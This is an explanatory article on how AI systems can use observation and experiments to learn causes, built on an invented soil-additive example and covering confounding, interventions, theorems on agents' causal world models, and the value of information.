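# Experiments by AI systems to learn causes: methods, value and safety

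## Causes, correlations and interventions

Causal inference is the branch of statistics and computer science concerned with what affects what. It uses records of what happened when nobody interfered, and experiments in which somebody changed one thing and observed what else changed. For most of the field's history, people designed and ran the experiments. AI systems now do part of that work. They read results, choose the next test and, in some laboratories, direct the robots that perform it. The following invented example shows why an experiment can answer a question that records alone cannot.

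### An additive that does nothing

Suppose a merchant sells a soil additive in a district with 200 plots of farmland, 100 on good soil and 100 on poor soil. Farmers with good soil buy more of it, so 80 of the 100 good plots get the additive, compared with 20 of the 100 poor ones. The additive has no effect, so 80% of plots on good soil and 40% of plots on poor soil yield well with or without it.

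| | With the additive | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Good soil | 64 of 80 plots yield well | 16 of 20 |
| Poor soil | 8 of 20 | 32 of 80 |
| All plots | 72 of 100 (72%) | 48 of 100 (48%) |

Anyone who reads only the bottom row sees a gap of 24 percentage points and may well buy the additive. More records of the same kind would not help, because 200,000 plots would show the same gap more precisely.

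If a coin decides which plots get the additive, then on average 50 of every 100 treated plots lie on good soil and 50 on poor. Of these, 40 on good soil and 20 on poor soil yield well, or 60% overall. The untreated plots also average 60%. A single trial would rarely match both figures exactly, because with 100 plots in each group the difference has a standard error of about 7 points. A larger trial would reduce that error, but collecting more of the farmers' records would not reduce the 24-point difference in them.

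Soil quality is a *confounder* here, a common cause of two variables that makes them correlate even if neither affects the other. *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives a medical example in which age affects both how much people exercise and how healthy their hearts are. The fact that people who exercise have healthier hearts therefore does not establish what exercise would do for everyone else.

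### Graphs, equations and do(X = x)

A *causal graph* is a diagram whose arrows run from direct causes to their effects, without cycles unless stated otherwise. For the 200 plots it has two arrows, soil → additive and soil → yield, and none between additive and yield. A *structural causal model* adds an equation for each variable, giving its value from its direct causes and noise, where noise stands for everything the model leaves out:

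- soil = noise
- additive = f(soil, noise)
- yield = g(soil, noise)

In this case, f gives a probability of 0.8 that a farmer with good soil uses the additive, and 0.2 for a farmer with poor soil. The function g gives a probability of 0.8 that the yield is good on good soil, and 0.4 on poor soil.

An *intervention* sets a variable from outside. It is written do(X = x), to distinguish it from observing that X = x. In the model, do(X = x) replaces the equation for X with "X = x" and leaves every other equation unchanged. In the graph, it removes the arrows into X and keeps the arrows out of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the example of a gas grill with its knob set to high. If someone sets the flame to low by other means, the meat comes out rare but the gas level does not change, because an intervention can affect only variables that lie downstream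 in the graph.

For the plots, the difference between seeing and doing comes down to two sums:

P(good yield | additive) = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.72

P(good yield | do(additive)) = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.60

Both lines use the same yields for the two soils, 0.8 and 0.4, and differ only in the weights. The first line weights each soil by its share of the plots whose farmers chose the additive, and the second by its share of the whole district.

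Every number in the second line comes from the farmers' records, so someone who has measured the soil, and knows that soil is the only confounder, can compute the result of the experiment without running it. If nobody measured the soil, the sum cannot be computed. Dasgupta and colleagues note that for many graphs with unobserved confounders, the only way to find the effect is to perform the intervention.

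Pearl (2009) argues in *Causal inference in statistics* that statistical methods alone can neither detect nor correct confounding, because a probability distribution contains no information about how it would change under new conditions. That information has to come from causal assumptions, which only experimental control can verify. The table above illustrates this. Suppose the additive improves the soil, so that 80 of 100 treated plots end up with good soil, compared with 20 of 100 untreated plots. If yields depend on soil as before, every cell in the table stays the same. But the additive now raises the share of plots with good yields from 48% to 72%, and an analyst who adjusted for soil would remove a real effect.

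### Causal graphs that fit the same data

A stands for the additive, B for soil quality and C for yield. The graph is A←B→C if the additive does nothing, and A→B→C if it improves the soil. A third possibility is A←B←C, where a heavy crop leaves the soil in better condition and farmers then treat the better soil. In all three graphs, A and C are correlated, but the correlation disappears among plots with the same soil quality.

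No amount of observational data can distinguish between the causal graphs A→B→C, A←B→C and A←B←C. *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models* (Verma and Pearl, 1990) shows why. The first graph is specified by the probabilities P(a), P(b|a) and P(c|b), and the second by P(b), P(a|b) and P(c|b). By Bayes' law, P(a)P(b|a) = P(b)P(a|b), so the probabilities for one graph determine those for the other, and either graph could have produced any data that the other could. The same argument applies to A←B←C.

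A→B←C requires P(a), P(c) and P(b|a,c), which none of the other sets can supply. It also implies a different independence, in which A and C are unrelated overall but become related among cases with the same B. If irrigation (A) and rainfall (C) both raise a plot's yield (B), for example, the two may be unrelated across all plots, but among plots that yielded well, an unirrigated one probably had rain.

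Causal graphs that imply the same conditional independences form a *Markov equivalence class*, and independence tests on observational data cannot distinguish between them. Verma and Pearl's general rule is that two graphs belong to the same class exactly when they have the same links, ignoring direction, and the same places where arrows from two unlinked variables meet. Even identifying the class requires an assumption called faithfulness, that the data contain no independences beyond those the graph implies. Faithfulness fails if, for example, an additive helps the crop by one route and harms it equally by another.

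Extra knowledge can shrink the class of possible graphs. The simplest kind is time order. If the soil survey predates the additive, the additive cannot have caused the survey's findings. The form of the equations can also help. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, observation alone can identify the whole graph when the equations are linear, the noise is independent and non-Gaussian, and there are no hidden common causes. This does not work when the noise is Gaussian, or when the variables are discrete and the equations unrestricted, as with the farmers' yes-or-no records. Allowing for hidden common causes makes the class larger.

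Interventions separate the graphs by cutting different arrows in each.

| True graph | Someone sets the additive (A) | Someone sets the soil (B) |
|---|---|---|
| A→B→C | Soil and yield respond | Yield responds, use of the additive does not |
| A←B→C | Neither responds | Both respond |
| A←B←C | Neither responds | Use of the additive responds, yield does not |

Setting the soil identifies the true graph in one experiment. Setting the additive tells the merchant's customers whether to buy it, but two of the graphs remain possible. *Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Inferring Causal Structure* (2021) notes more generally that some graphs may remain indistinguishable even after an intervention, which is why algorithms for this task focus on choosing the next intervention.

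### Hard, soft and randomised interventions

All the interventions so far have been *hard* interventions (also called surgical, ideal or structural), which cut the target off from its usual causes. A *soft* intervention changes how the target responds to its causes without cutting any arrows. *Interventional Experiment Design for Causal Structure Learning* (2019) writes the target of a hard intervention as a function of the experimenter's setting and noise, and includes the original causes as well when the intervention is soft. *Generative Intervention Models for Causal Perturbation Modeling* (2024) gives the complete knockout of a gene as an example of a hard intervention and gene silencing as an example of a soft one.

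*Interventions and Causal Inference*, by Eberhardt and Scheines, uses income to illustrate a soft intervention. An experimenter could in principle assign people incomes at random, but this would be extremely expensive, and it would be unethical to assign anyone an income too low to live on. Adding $10,000 a year to people's existing incomes avoids both problems. This intervention is soft because income still depends on education and family background, so the confounding remains.

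Suppose a subsidy raises use of the additive to 90 of the 100 good plots and 60 of the 100 poor ones. Of the 150 treated plots, 96 (64%) now yield well, compared with 24 of the 50 untreated plots (48%). Comparing the two groups still makes the additive look effective, although it does nothing. The subsidy can still help reveal this if it was introduced for reasons unrelated to the soil or the harvest. Many more plots received the additive, but the number yielding well across the district stayed at 120 of 200. Eberhardt and Scheines use the same reasoning to show that soft interventions can sometimes recover a causal graph despite a hidden confounder, though they also give a three-variable graph in which this fails.

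A hard intervention is not always more informative than a soft one, because it cuts the arrows into its target and so destroys evidence about what normally causes that target, which a soft intervention preserves. The sources differ on which is easier to perform. Eberhardt and Scheines present soft interventions partly as a fallback when a hard one is impossible, too expensive or unethical, whereas the 2019 paper on experiment design describes soft ones as often more challenging. The answer probably depends on the system. A subsidy is easy to announce, but shifting one gene's activity by a known amount without disturbing its neighbours may not be easy. Experimenters also do not always know which variables they have intervened on. The method in *SCOUT* (2026), built for soft interventions in graphs with feedback loops, has to infer the targets along with the graph.

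*Randomised assignment* is a hard intervention in which chance picks the value. When a coin toss replaces the farmer's choice as the only cause of who gets the additive, it removes the influence of soil, wealth and anything else that nobody thought to measure. Adjusting the records for soil removes only the influence of soil. The method grew out of agricultural trials. Fisher (1926) wrote *The arrangement of field experiments* for the agricultural station at Rothamsted in England, where statisticians wanted trials that were more precise and also gave a valid estimate of their own error. According to Cox (2004), randomisation let researchers draw conclusions about treatment effects and state the uncertainty as a probability, justified by the randomisation itself. The method depends on compliance. If farmers can ignore the coin toss, it only influences their use of the additive, and the intervention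 on that use becomes a soft one.

### Analysing, proposing and carrying out

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an intervention as a causal process that comes suitably from outside the system and need not involve human action. Software can therefore intervene, just as a person can. It can also carry out some parts of an experiment and not others.

An AI system that *analyses* experiments run by other people has interventional data, not just observations. It can conclude from the results of the coin-toss trial that the additive is useless. But it cannot choose what the experiments test. If every trial on file varied the additive and none varied the soil, two of the three graphs above will fit the results equally well, however they are analysed.

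An AI system may *propose* a new experiment, specifying which variable to set, to what value, on which plots, and what to measure afterwards. Part of this needs no modern AI. Pearl points out that when a causal graph shows existing data to be insufficient, an investigator can use the graph to identify which further observations or experiments would suffice. A *propose-only system* can suggest experiments but cannot carry them out, so nothing in the field changes until someone acts on a suggestion.

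An AI system may carry out an experiment itself by sending commands to a robot, a website or a dosing pump. A system that chooses actions in several steps and receives their results is called an *agent*. An agent with such equipment can run one experiment, analyze the outcome and begin the next.

Dasgupta and colleagues trained a neural network on simulated causal graphs of five variables, one of them always hidden. In one setting, the network only observed the variables. In another, it had four steps to set variables before predicting the effect of a new intervention. In this second setting, the researchers compared an "active" agent, which chose the variables itself, with a "random" agent, for which they were chosen at random. Both agents had to interpret the results, so the comparison separates the skill of choosing experiments from the skill of interpreting their results.

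Simulations usually combine proposing an intervention and carrying it out in one step. *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026) tests language-model agents this way. The agent receives observational data, requests hard interventions up to a fixed budget and submits a graph. The software executes each valid request and returns fresh data. Nobody needs to review the requests, because the variables are only numbers. With real plots, patients or power grids, a person can review a request before it is carried out. Whether someone should do so is a separate question from how good the request is.

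Acting on the world is not by itself an experiment, either. Suppose an agent wants good harvests and gives the additive to the plots that look most promising, as the farmers did. It will also record 72% against 48%. To learn whether the additive works, it would have to assign the additive by coin flip, or record exactly what it based each choice on and adjust for that, as the second calculation above does for soil.

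If the farmers had a soil survey from before the additive went on sale, and good reason to think that nothing else confounds the comparison, they could calculate the additive's effect by adjusting for soil and skip the trial. Otherwise, a trial would take a season, and it is worth running only if the result might change what they buy. It also carries a risk, because if the additive had been poisonous instead of useless, the coin tosses would have put it on about 100 plots. An AI system that experiments also has to judge when it needs experiments, what they are worth, and what they put at risk.

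## When an AI system needs experiments of its own

The farmers' case for skipping the trial rested on data from the soil survey and on the assumption that nothing else confounded the comparison. An AI system that learns from records also depends on assumptions, however large it is. A theorem about causal models shows how general this problem is.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

The computer scientist Judea Pearl divided causal questions into three layers. Layer 1, seeing, covers questions such as how likely a good yield is on plots whose farmers chose the additive. Layer 2, doing, covers questions such as how likely a good yield would be if someone put the additive on every plot. Layer 3, imagining, covers questions such as whether a particular plot that got the additive and failed would have done well without it. A structural causal model with every equation and probability filled in is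 enough to answer all three kinds of question.

In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021) ask when the answers at one layer of Pearl's hierarchy determine the answers at the next. A higher layer *collapses* to a lower one if every model that matches the true model on the lower layer also matches it on the higher one. Their *causal hierarchy theorem* states that for almost every structural causal model, no layer collapses.

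If a list of probabilities describes each model, the set of all models fills a region of space. "Almost every" means that the models with a collapse have zero volume in that region, just as a line has zero area on a page. A model drawn at random from a smooth distribution therefore has probability zero of being one of them. In one such model, X is a fair coin and Y always copies X, so experiments settle every layer 3 question about the pair. A collapse between seeing and doing never occurs, because for every structural causal model, another one produces the same observations but responds differently to some intervention.

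One of their examples concerns a treatment and recovery. It amounts to four types of patient, each a quarter of the population:

| Type | Takes the treatment unprompted | Recovers as things stand | Recovers if everyone is treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | No |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | No | No | Yes |
| 4 | No | Yes | Yes |

In the records, half of the treated patients recover and so do half of the untreated ones, as would happen if the treatment were useless. Yet treating everyone would raise the recovery rate from 50% to 75%, because patients of type 3 would benefit from the treatment but never take it unprompted. Records can also make a treatment that is harmful on average look beneficial. In another of the chapter's examples, doctors choose the patients a drug will help, so survival is 43 percentage points higher among those who take it, but giving the drug to everyone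 would lower survival by 15 points compared with giving it to nobody.

Similarly, experiments cannot always show what would have happened to an individual under a different treatment. Suppose half of all patients recover only with a treatment and the other half only without it. Both arms of a trial would show 50% recovery, as they would if the treatment had no effect and half of patients recovered anyway. The trial therefore could not establish whether a particular patient who died would have lived in the other arm.

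The theorem leaves room for causal conclusions from observation, provided that the analyst adds suitable assumptions.

### What observation can settle

*Adjustment*, the calculation used for soil in the previous section, requires measurements of enough variables to remove the confounding, none of them affected by the additive. It also requires treated and untreated plots on each kind of soil. If every farmer with good soil had bought the additive, the records would contain no untreated plots with good soil to compare with the treated ones.

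An analyst who has not measured the soil may still be able to use an *instrument*, a variable that changes how many farmers use the additive and has no other connection with the harvest. The subsidy in the previous section could be one. It raised use from 50% to 75% of plots, while the share of plots with a good yield stayed at 60%. Dividing the change in that share by the change in use gives 0/25, or no effect. If the share had risen to 65%, the estimate would be 5/25, meaning that the additive raises the chance of a good yield by 20 percentage points on the plots where the subsidy changed the farmer's choice. This calculation fails if the subsidy arrived in an unusually wet year, or if farmers spent the money they saved on better seed. The 20-point estimate also assumes that the subsidy did not discourage any farmer from using the additive.

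In a *natural experiment*, an event that nobody arranged for research determines who gets the treatment. A bridge closure might keep the merchant out of half the district's villages for a season. Comparing harvests in the two halves is then almost as good as a trial, if the villages were otherwise alike and the closure affected harvests only by keeping the additive away. If it also kept out seasonal labourers, the comparison would mix the effect of losing the labourers with the effect of losing the additive.

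Assumptions about noise can show which of two variables causes the other. Suppose X is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and Y is X plus independent noise with the same distribution. For every value of X, the possible values of Y cover a range of length 1. But the range of possible values of X depends on Y. If Y is 1, X could be anything from 0 to 1, but if Y is 0.1, X must lie between 0 and 0.1. X therefore can't be written as a function of Y plus noise that is independent of Y. An analyst who assumes that the effect equals a function of the cause plus independent noise can conclude that X causes Y, though a hidden common cause could have produced the same data.

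Analysts can partly test some of these assumptions. If neither direction leaves independent noise, for example, the noise assumption is wrong. But they cannot confirm from the harvest records that every confounder was measured, or that the subsidy had no side effects. That knowledge has to come from elsewhere, and for an AI system the source is often text. The causal hierarchy theorem limits what follows from layer 1 information, but a language model's training data also includes a good deal of layer 2 information, such as results of interventions from agronomy textbooks and trial reports.

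### What a robust agent must know

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an AI system needs some causal knowledge to do its job well if the job includes coping with enough kinds of change.

The theorem concerns an agent that observes some variables in its environment, makes one decision and receives a payoff that depends on both. The decision does not alter the environment, just as labelling a photograph does not alter what it shows. The environment then shifts when someone fixes a variable or changes it by a rule that ignores all the other variables, such as adding a constant. The shift may also be a random choice among several such changes. The agent knows which shift has happened but cannot practise under the new conditions. Its *regret* is the best achievable expected payoff minus the agent's own, and the theorem requires regret of at most δ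 after every such shift to any variable. It also requires that the best decision depend on the environment's probabilities, since otherwise one decision could suit every case.

If an agent meets these conditions, in almost all environments anyone who knows the payoffs and watches the agent's decisions can reconstruct the causal graph and the probabilities for every variable that influences the payoff. The reconstruction is exact when δ is zero. For small δ, the errors in the probabilities grow in proportion to δ, and the reconstructed graph may omit weak arrows.

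The proof looks for the point at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose a grain dealer's software decides whether to rent a barn. Renting earns 1 if the harvest is good and loses 1 if it is poor, while not renting earns 0. Let p be the probability of a good harvest after do(additive). Someone who wants to learn p from the software's decisions describes a lottery to it: with probability q the plot gets the additive, and with probability 1 − q a flood ruins the harvest. The expected payoff from renting is

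q(2p − 1) − (1 − q) = 2pq − 1

which is positive when q is above 1/(2p). If an optimal agent starts renting at q = 0.83, p must be about 0.6. Repeating the exercise for a plot that does not get the additive shows whether p changes, and therefore whether the additive affects the yield.

The same example shows why low regret requires causal knowledge. An agent that mistook the farmers' 72% for the effect of the additive would start renting at q = 0.69. At q = 0.75 it would rent and lose 0.10 on average, whereas not renting would lose nothing. A tight bound on regret rules out that mistake. Richens and Everitt also showed, in randomly generated environments, that their method could recover causal models from an agent's decisions.

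A robust agent could meet the condition in Richens and Everitt's theorem without having done any experiments, because they specify the agent's decisions but not the data that produced them. A programmer could have typed in the correct causal model, or the agent could have learned it from other people's trials. One of their examples is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already received some treatment. To decide well from the first day, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases affect symptoms, but could have learned this at medical school. The agent in the theorem has no means of experimenting, because its decision cannot change the environment.

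The theorem does imply that the agent's training data and built-in assumptions were together enough to identify the causal model. Richens and Everitt apply this to a classifier that learns from pairs of features and labels. Without further assumptions, such pairs do not determine whether the labels cause the features, so the classifier is not guaranteed to adapt to every shift in either. Unlabelled examples from shifted environments can in principle supply the missing information, because an intervention on the labels changes the features only if the labels cause them. The classifier does not carry out these interventions itself and only observes their results.

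The theorem also sets a very demanding condition, because it requires an agent to be robust to interventions on every variable in the environment. Richens and Everitt expect agents that are robust to fewer shifts to have learned less complete causal knowledge. Good performance on ordinary tests is therefore weak evidence that a system has a full causal model.

### What general agents can leave unlearned

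*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies agents whose actions do change the environment. The agent can see the environment's whole state, and each of its goals consists of up to n sub-goals in sequence. For each goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

Suppose someone wants to extract the probability P that action a in state s leads to state s′. They set the agent an either-or goal, to try the action many times and reach s′ either at most k times or more than k times. The agent has to commit to one of these with its first move. If P is high, a good agent bets on "more than k" until k becomes large, so the value of k at which its bet changes gives an estimate of P. The error is at most

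√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For a perfect agent and P = 0.5, this is 0.10 when n is 51 and 0.05 when n is 201. Agents that succeed at longer goals must therefore have more accurate models. This doesn't apply to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, because their decisions can be optimal without revealing anything about P.

Richens and colleagues tested the method in a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions. They recovered the transition probabilities with low average error, even though the agent failed completely at some goals. They had trained the agent on records of random actions, so it learned from randomised interventions that it had not chosen.

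Two papers relax the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) covers agents that act partly at random and see only part of the environment, and it requires success on a much smaller set of goals. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires low regret only on average, rather than on every goal. It also explains that the recovered probabilities can be read as causal effects only if the agent's choice of an action works like setting that action from outside. The records don't meet this condition in the farming example, because the soil influenced both the farmers' choices and their harvests.

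These results leave some causal facts unidentified. Suppose a greenhouse controller records soil moisture and leaf temperature at the same moments. It could learn exactly what watering does to each of them without learning whether moisture affects temperature or temperature affects moisture. Richens and colleagues point out that almost any set of transition probabilities is compatible with both directions. The controller does not need to know the direction to pursue new goals in the same greenhouse, but it may need to know it once someone changes one variable directly, such as by shading the leaves. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. Nayebi adds that even perfect knowledge of what each action does would not, in general, settle layer 3 questions about what a different action would have done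 on the same occasion. Theorems of this type also cannot show that an agent has learned distinctions that its goals never test.

### Learning to experiment from someone else's experiments

An agent can also learn how to experiment by watching. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained an agent to imitate records of an expert's interventions. The agent could then experiment on causal structures it had not seen in training. It still had to intervene at test time, because the records did not show which structure it was facing.

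The network that Dasgupta and colleagues trained in 2019 learned its strategy through its own actions and the rewards they brought, so the two projects differ in where the strategy came from. In both, the agent intervened on the new structure before it exploited what it had found. The 2023 experiments are old by the standards of language models, but the distinction between method and result still holds. A system can learn how to run a controlled comparison from a large body of text, but that text cannot contain the result of a comparison that nobody has made, though it may contain enough to predict it.

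### The kernel obstruction theorem

Language models may also fail at causal questions that can be answered from the text they are given. *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (Roy and Parbhoo, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation. It uses the Corr2Cause benchmark, in which a model reads a list of correlations and independences among variables with names like A and B, and must decide whether a causal claim holds in every graph that fits the list. The answer follows logically from the list, so no experiment is necessary.

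Their *kernel obstruction theorem* concerns predictors that turn each input into a fixed set of features and score it by a weighted sum of those features. A *kernel* is a function that measures how similar two inputs are in terms of their features. Let B be the maximum size of the weights and κ the maximum size of the features. If two inputs have a similarity of at least 1 − δ, their scores can differ by at most

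Bκ√(2δ)

This is because the features of such inputs differ by at most κ√(2δ), and weights of size B can multiply that difference by at most B. If Bκ is 10, the largest possible gap is 2 when δ is 0.02 and 0.2 when δ is 0.0002.

Roy and Parbhoo argue that δ shrinks in proportion to 1/d² in a problem with d variables, because the list of correlations grows with the number of pairs of variables while the text that separates a right answer from a wrong one stays about the same length. The largest possible gap in scores then shrinks in proportion to 1/d, so it is about a quarter as large with 24 variables as with 6. To keep the gap constant, the weights would have to grow without limit as d increases.

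A neural network fits this description only in the *lazy regime*, where training changes its parameters so little that its features stay almost fixed and it learns by reweighting them. Outside that regime, a network learns new features, which can distinguish inputs that the old ones could not. Roy and Parbhoo apply the theorem to fine-tuning on example answers, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and learning from examples in a prompt, assuming in each case that the kernel description holds. They acknowledge in an appendix that a model can escape the obstruction by leaving the lazy regime.

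The paper's main illustration is mistaken. The paper claims that the chain V₁→V₂→V₃ and the fork V₁←V₂→V₃ are not Markov equivalent and require opposite answers from identical lists. They are equivalent, as the previous section showed for the additive. The benchmark asks what holds in every graph that fits the list, so the same list and claim must always have the same answer. This error does not invalidate the inequality, but the inequality is relevant only to pairs of graphs that differ in just a few of the independences they imply.

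The proposed remedy is to ask the model about the effects of single interventions instead of asking it which graph is correct. The model first suggests some candidate graphs. A separate program then picks the question of the form "does V₂ change if someone sets V₁?" whose answer should best separate the candidates. The model answers, and the program raises the probability of the graphs that predicted this answer and lowers that of the others. This repeats for up to 20 rounds. In the paper's tests, the procedure did far better than asking the same models directly.

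Nobody sets any variable in this procedure, despite the wording of the questions. The same model answers them from the same list, so it gains no new evidence about the system. If the list fits both A→B→C and A←B→C, it cannot show whether C would change if someone set A, however many times the program repeats the question. Breaking a problem into smaller questions may help a model use the information it has, but distinguishing those two graphs would require a real intervention or an added assumption.

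The paper's guarantee of fast convergence also looks too strong. With eight candidate graphs and answers that are right 99% of the time, the formula gives a probability of at least 92% of finding the correct graph after one round, but one yes-or-no answer cannot reliably identify one graph out of eight. The proof assumes that every question separates the true graph from all the other candidates at once. In practice, most of the models needed 8 to 12 rounds.

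There is little evidence that the obstruction affects current models. On graphs of 7 to 24 variables, Roy and Parbhoo's fine-tuned baseline was RoBERTa-Large, which has only 355 million parameters. Every correct answer in that test was "no", so a program that always answered "no" would have had a perfect score. The theorem does not cover reinforcement learning, which developers now commonly use to train models that write out long chains of reasoning. Its estimate of δ also assumes that the reasoning behind two competing answers differs only in the final step. A model that checks the independences one by one, or runs a causal discovery program, may produce different text much earlier. Roy and Parbhoo cite other researchers who got strong results from the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 when they prompted them with a standard discovery algorithm. The theorem may explain why light fine-tuning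 fails on large graphs, but it does not establish a limit on language models in general.

### Which questions need a new intervention

An AI system or its user can check whether existing evidence is enough by looking for two causal models that fit everything known but give different answers. "Everything known" includes published experiments, the order of events and any assumptions that someone is prepared to defend. If no such pair exists, the answer follows from what is already known, and an experiment would only check the assumptions or reduce statistical error. If a pair does exist, more data of the same kind will not help. The next step is then to find out something on which the two models differ, either through a measurement, such as a soil survey, or through an intervention.

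| Question | Existing evidence that could answer it | When it takes a new intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Which plots will yield well next year if nothing changes? | The farmers' records | Never |
| Would the additive raise yields here? | A soil survey, if soil is the only confounder; an instrument; a trial on similar land | When none of these is available and credible |
| Does good soil cause heavy crops, or do heavy crops improve the soil? | The order of events; a defensible assumption about the noise | When the records show both at the same moment and the noise assumption is doubtful |
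| What would a newly invented additive do? | Well-tested chemistry; trials of close relatives | When these leave the answer open, as they often will |
| Would this plot have failed without the additive? | A fully specified causal model | An intervention may narrow the range of answers but usually cannot settle it |

The second row includes trials on similar land, and calling the land "similar" is a causal assumption too. If the additive works only in acid soil, a trial on chalk is a poor guide to its effect in a district of peat. An AI system can read every published trial and still need one of its own because local conditions differ or have changed since the trials took place. The same is often true of software faults. A language model may have read thousands of reports of slow servers, several of which fit the symptoms of the one it is repairing. The quickest way to choose between the causes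 they describe may be to switch off one component and see whether the delay disappears.

The search for a rival model can also fail unnoticed. A system that overlooks a plausible confounder will find no two models that give different answers, and will conclude that the records are sufficient. When the answer matters, it is worth having a person or a second system look for a missed rival before anyone decides to skip the experiment.

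## What an experiment is worth

If two causal models fit everything known but give different answers, an experiment could tell them apart. Whether to run it depends on how the result would change a decision and on the resources and risks involved. The *value of information* is the expected gain in payoff from seeing a result before making a decision.

Suppose the merchant brings out a new additive, and a farmer thinks it has a 60% chance of working on her land. If she adopts it, she gains 100 if it works and loses 60 if it does not. Rejecting it gives her 0. Adopting is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 60 = 36 on average, so if she has to decide today, she adopts it.

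### Perfect and imperfect information

Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, describe a decision that can be preceded by an experiment as a game of four moves. The decision maker chooses an experiment, chance determines its result, the decision maker chooses an act, and chance determines the state of the world. They solve the game backwards by finding the best act after each possible result, averaging the payoffs of those acts over the results, and then comparing the experiments with each other and with not experimenting.

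The best conceivable experiment would tell the farmer for certain whether the additive works. She would adopt it in the 60% of cases where it does and reject it in the rest, which is worth 60 on average, or 24 more than deciding now. For acts a, states of the world s and payoffs U(a, s), the *expected value of perfect information* is

Σₛ P(s) maxₐ U(a, s) − maxₐ Σₛ P(s) U(a, s)

The lecture notes *The value of information* give a quicker way to get the same number, by calculating the expected loss from the act she would choose today. Adopting the additive is a mistake in 40% of cases and then loses her 60, so the expected loss is 0.4 × 60 = 24. No trial of the additive can be worth more than that, so she can turn down any that costs more without looking at its design.

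Real trials sometimes give wrong results. Suppose a trial comes out positive in 90% of cases where the additive works and in 20% of cases where it does not. The second and third columns below give the probability of each combination of trial result and whether the additive works. The last two columns multiply those probabilities by the payoffs to show how much each act would contribute to her average payoff.

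| Trial result | Additive works | Additive fails | Adopt | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.54 | 0.08 | 54 − 4.8 = 49.2 | 0 |
| Negative | 0.06 | 0.32 | 6 − 19.2 = −13.2 | 0 |

After a positive result the chance that the additive works is 0.54/0.62, or 87%, and she adopts it. After a negative result the chance is 0.06/0.38, or 16%, and she rejects it. This plan is worth 49.2, so the trial is worth 49.2 − 36 = 13.2. In general, for an experiment with results z, the value is

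Σ_z P(z) maxₐ Σₛ P(s|z) U(a, s) − maxₐ Σₛ P(s) U(a, s)

All of the 13.2 comes from negative results, because after a positive one she does what she would have done anyway. In 32% of cases she avoids losing 60 because of the trial, but in 6% of cases it leads her to reject an additive that would have earned her 100.

If the trial costs 10, it leaves her 3.2 better off. Raiffa and Schlaifer call this difference the net gain of sampling. A second independent trial would not be worth the same price. If the first result is positive, a second trial could not change her decision, because even a negative result would leave a 46% chance that the additive works, above the 37.5% needed to make adopting it worthwhile. If the first result is negative, a second trial could change her decision, but it would be worth only about 4.

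Waiting for a trial can also reduce the total payoff. Suppose the payoffs recur every season, the trial takes up the first one, and she could not tell from her ordinary harvests whether the additive works. Over three seasons, adopting now is worth 108 and waiting for the trial is worth 98.4. Over four seasons, adopting now is worth 144 and waiting is worth 147.6, before subtracting the cost of the trial.

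These sums treat every unit of money as equally valuable. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* distinguishes three measures that agree in that case but can differ otherwise. Schlaifer used the expected gain in money, and Raiffa and Schlaifer used the expected gain in utility. In the 1960s, the decision analyst Ronald Howard used the buying price, which is the most someone should pay for the result. Suppose the farmer has savings of 100 and her utility is the logarithm of her wealth, so that each further unit matters less to her. She would still adopt the additive today, but she should pay up to about 24.4 for the trial, because losing 60 of her 100 would hurt her badly. Her expected gain in utility from the trial is 0.25, which is hard to compare with anyone else's. The paper advises against using expected gain in utility to compare information across problems when attitudes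 to risk matter.

### Why a free result cannot lower the expected payoff

An ideal Bayesian assigns a probability to every possibility, revises these probabilities by Bayes' rule when evidence arrives, and picks the act with the highest expected payoff. Free information never lowers an ideal Bayesian's expected payoff. The usual reference for this result is a 1967 note by the statistician I. J. Good. *The Value of Knowledge*, by Skyrms, sets out Good's proof in full.

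A farmer who decides now must choose one of the last two columns of the table and take both of its entries, which gives 49.2 − 13.2 = 36 for adopting and 0 for rejecting. After the trial, the farmer can choose the better entry in each row, which gives 49.2 + 0 = 49.2. Choosing row by row cannot do worse than choosing a whole column, because the farmer could always choose the same column in every row.

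For any number of results and acts, let g(z, a) be the entry for result z and act a:

g(z, a) = Σₛ P(s) P(z|s) U(a, s)

In every row, the largest entry is at least as large as the entry for any particular act. Adding up the rows therefore gives

Σ_z maxₐ g(z, a) ≥ maxₐ Σ_z g(z, a)

The left side is the value of deciding after the experiment, and the right side is the value of deciding now. They are equal if the act that looks best today would still be best after every possible result. If some possible result would make another act strictly better, the experiment has positive value.

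Two people reached versions of this result before Good. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points to one by Hosiasson from 1931, and Ramsey (1990), in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, proved another in the 1920s in a note he never published. Ramsey plotted the best available expected payoff against the probability p of a proposition. For the farmer, the curve is flat at 0 until p reaches 0.375 and then rises along the line 160p − 60. The trial moves her probability from 0.6 to either 0.87 or 0.16. A straight line between the points on the curve at those two probabilities passes through 49.2 at p = 0.6, where the curve is at 36. The difference, 13.2, is the value of the trial.

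Ramsey assumed that the decision maker could adjust something continuously, such as a dose. Any result that shifts p then shifts the best dose, so the curve bends everywhere and the result is worth at least a little. The farmer's curve bends only at 0.375, so even a surprising result is worth nothing to her if it leaves p on the same side of that point.

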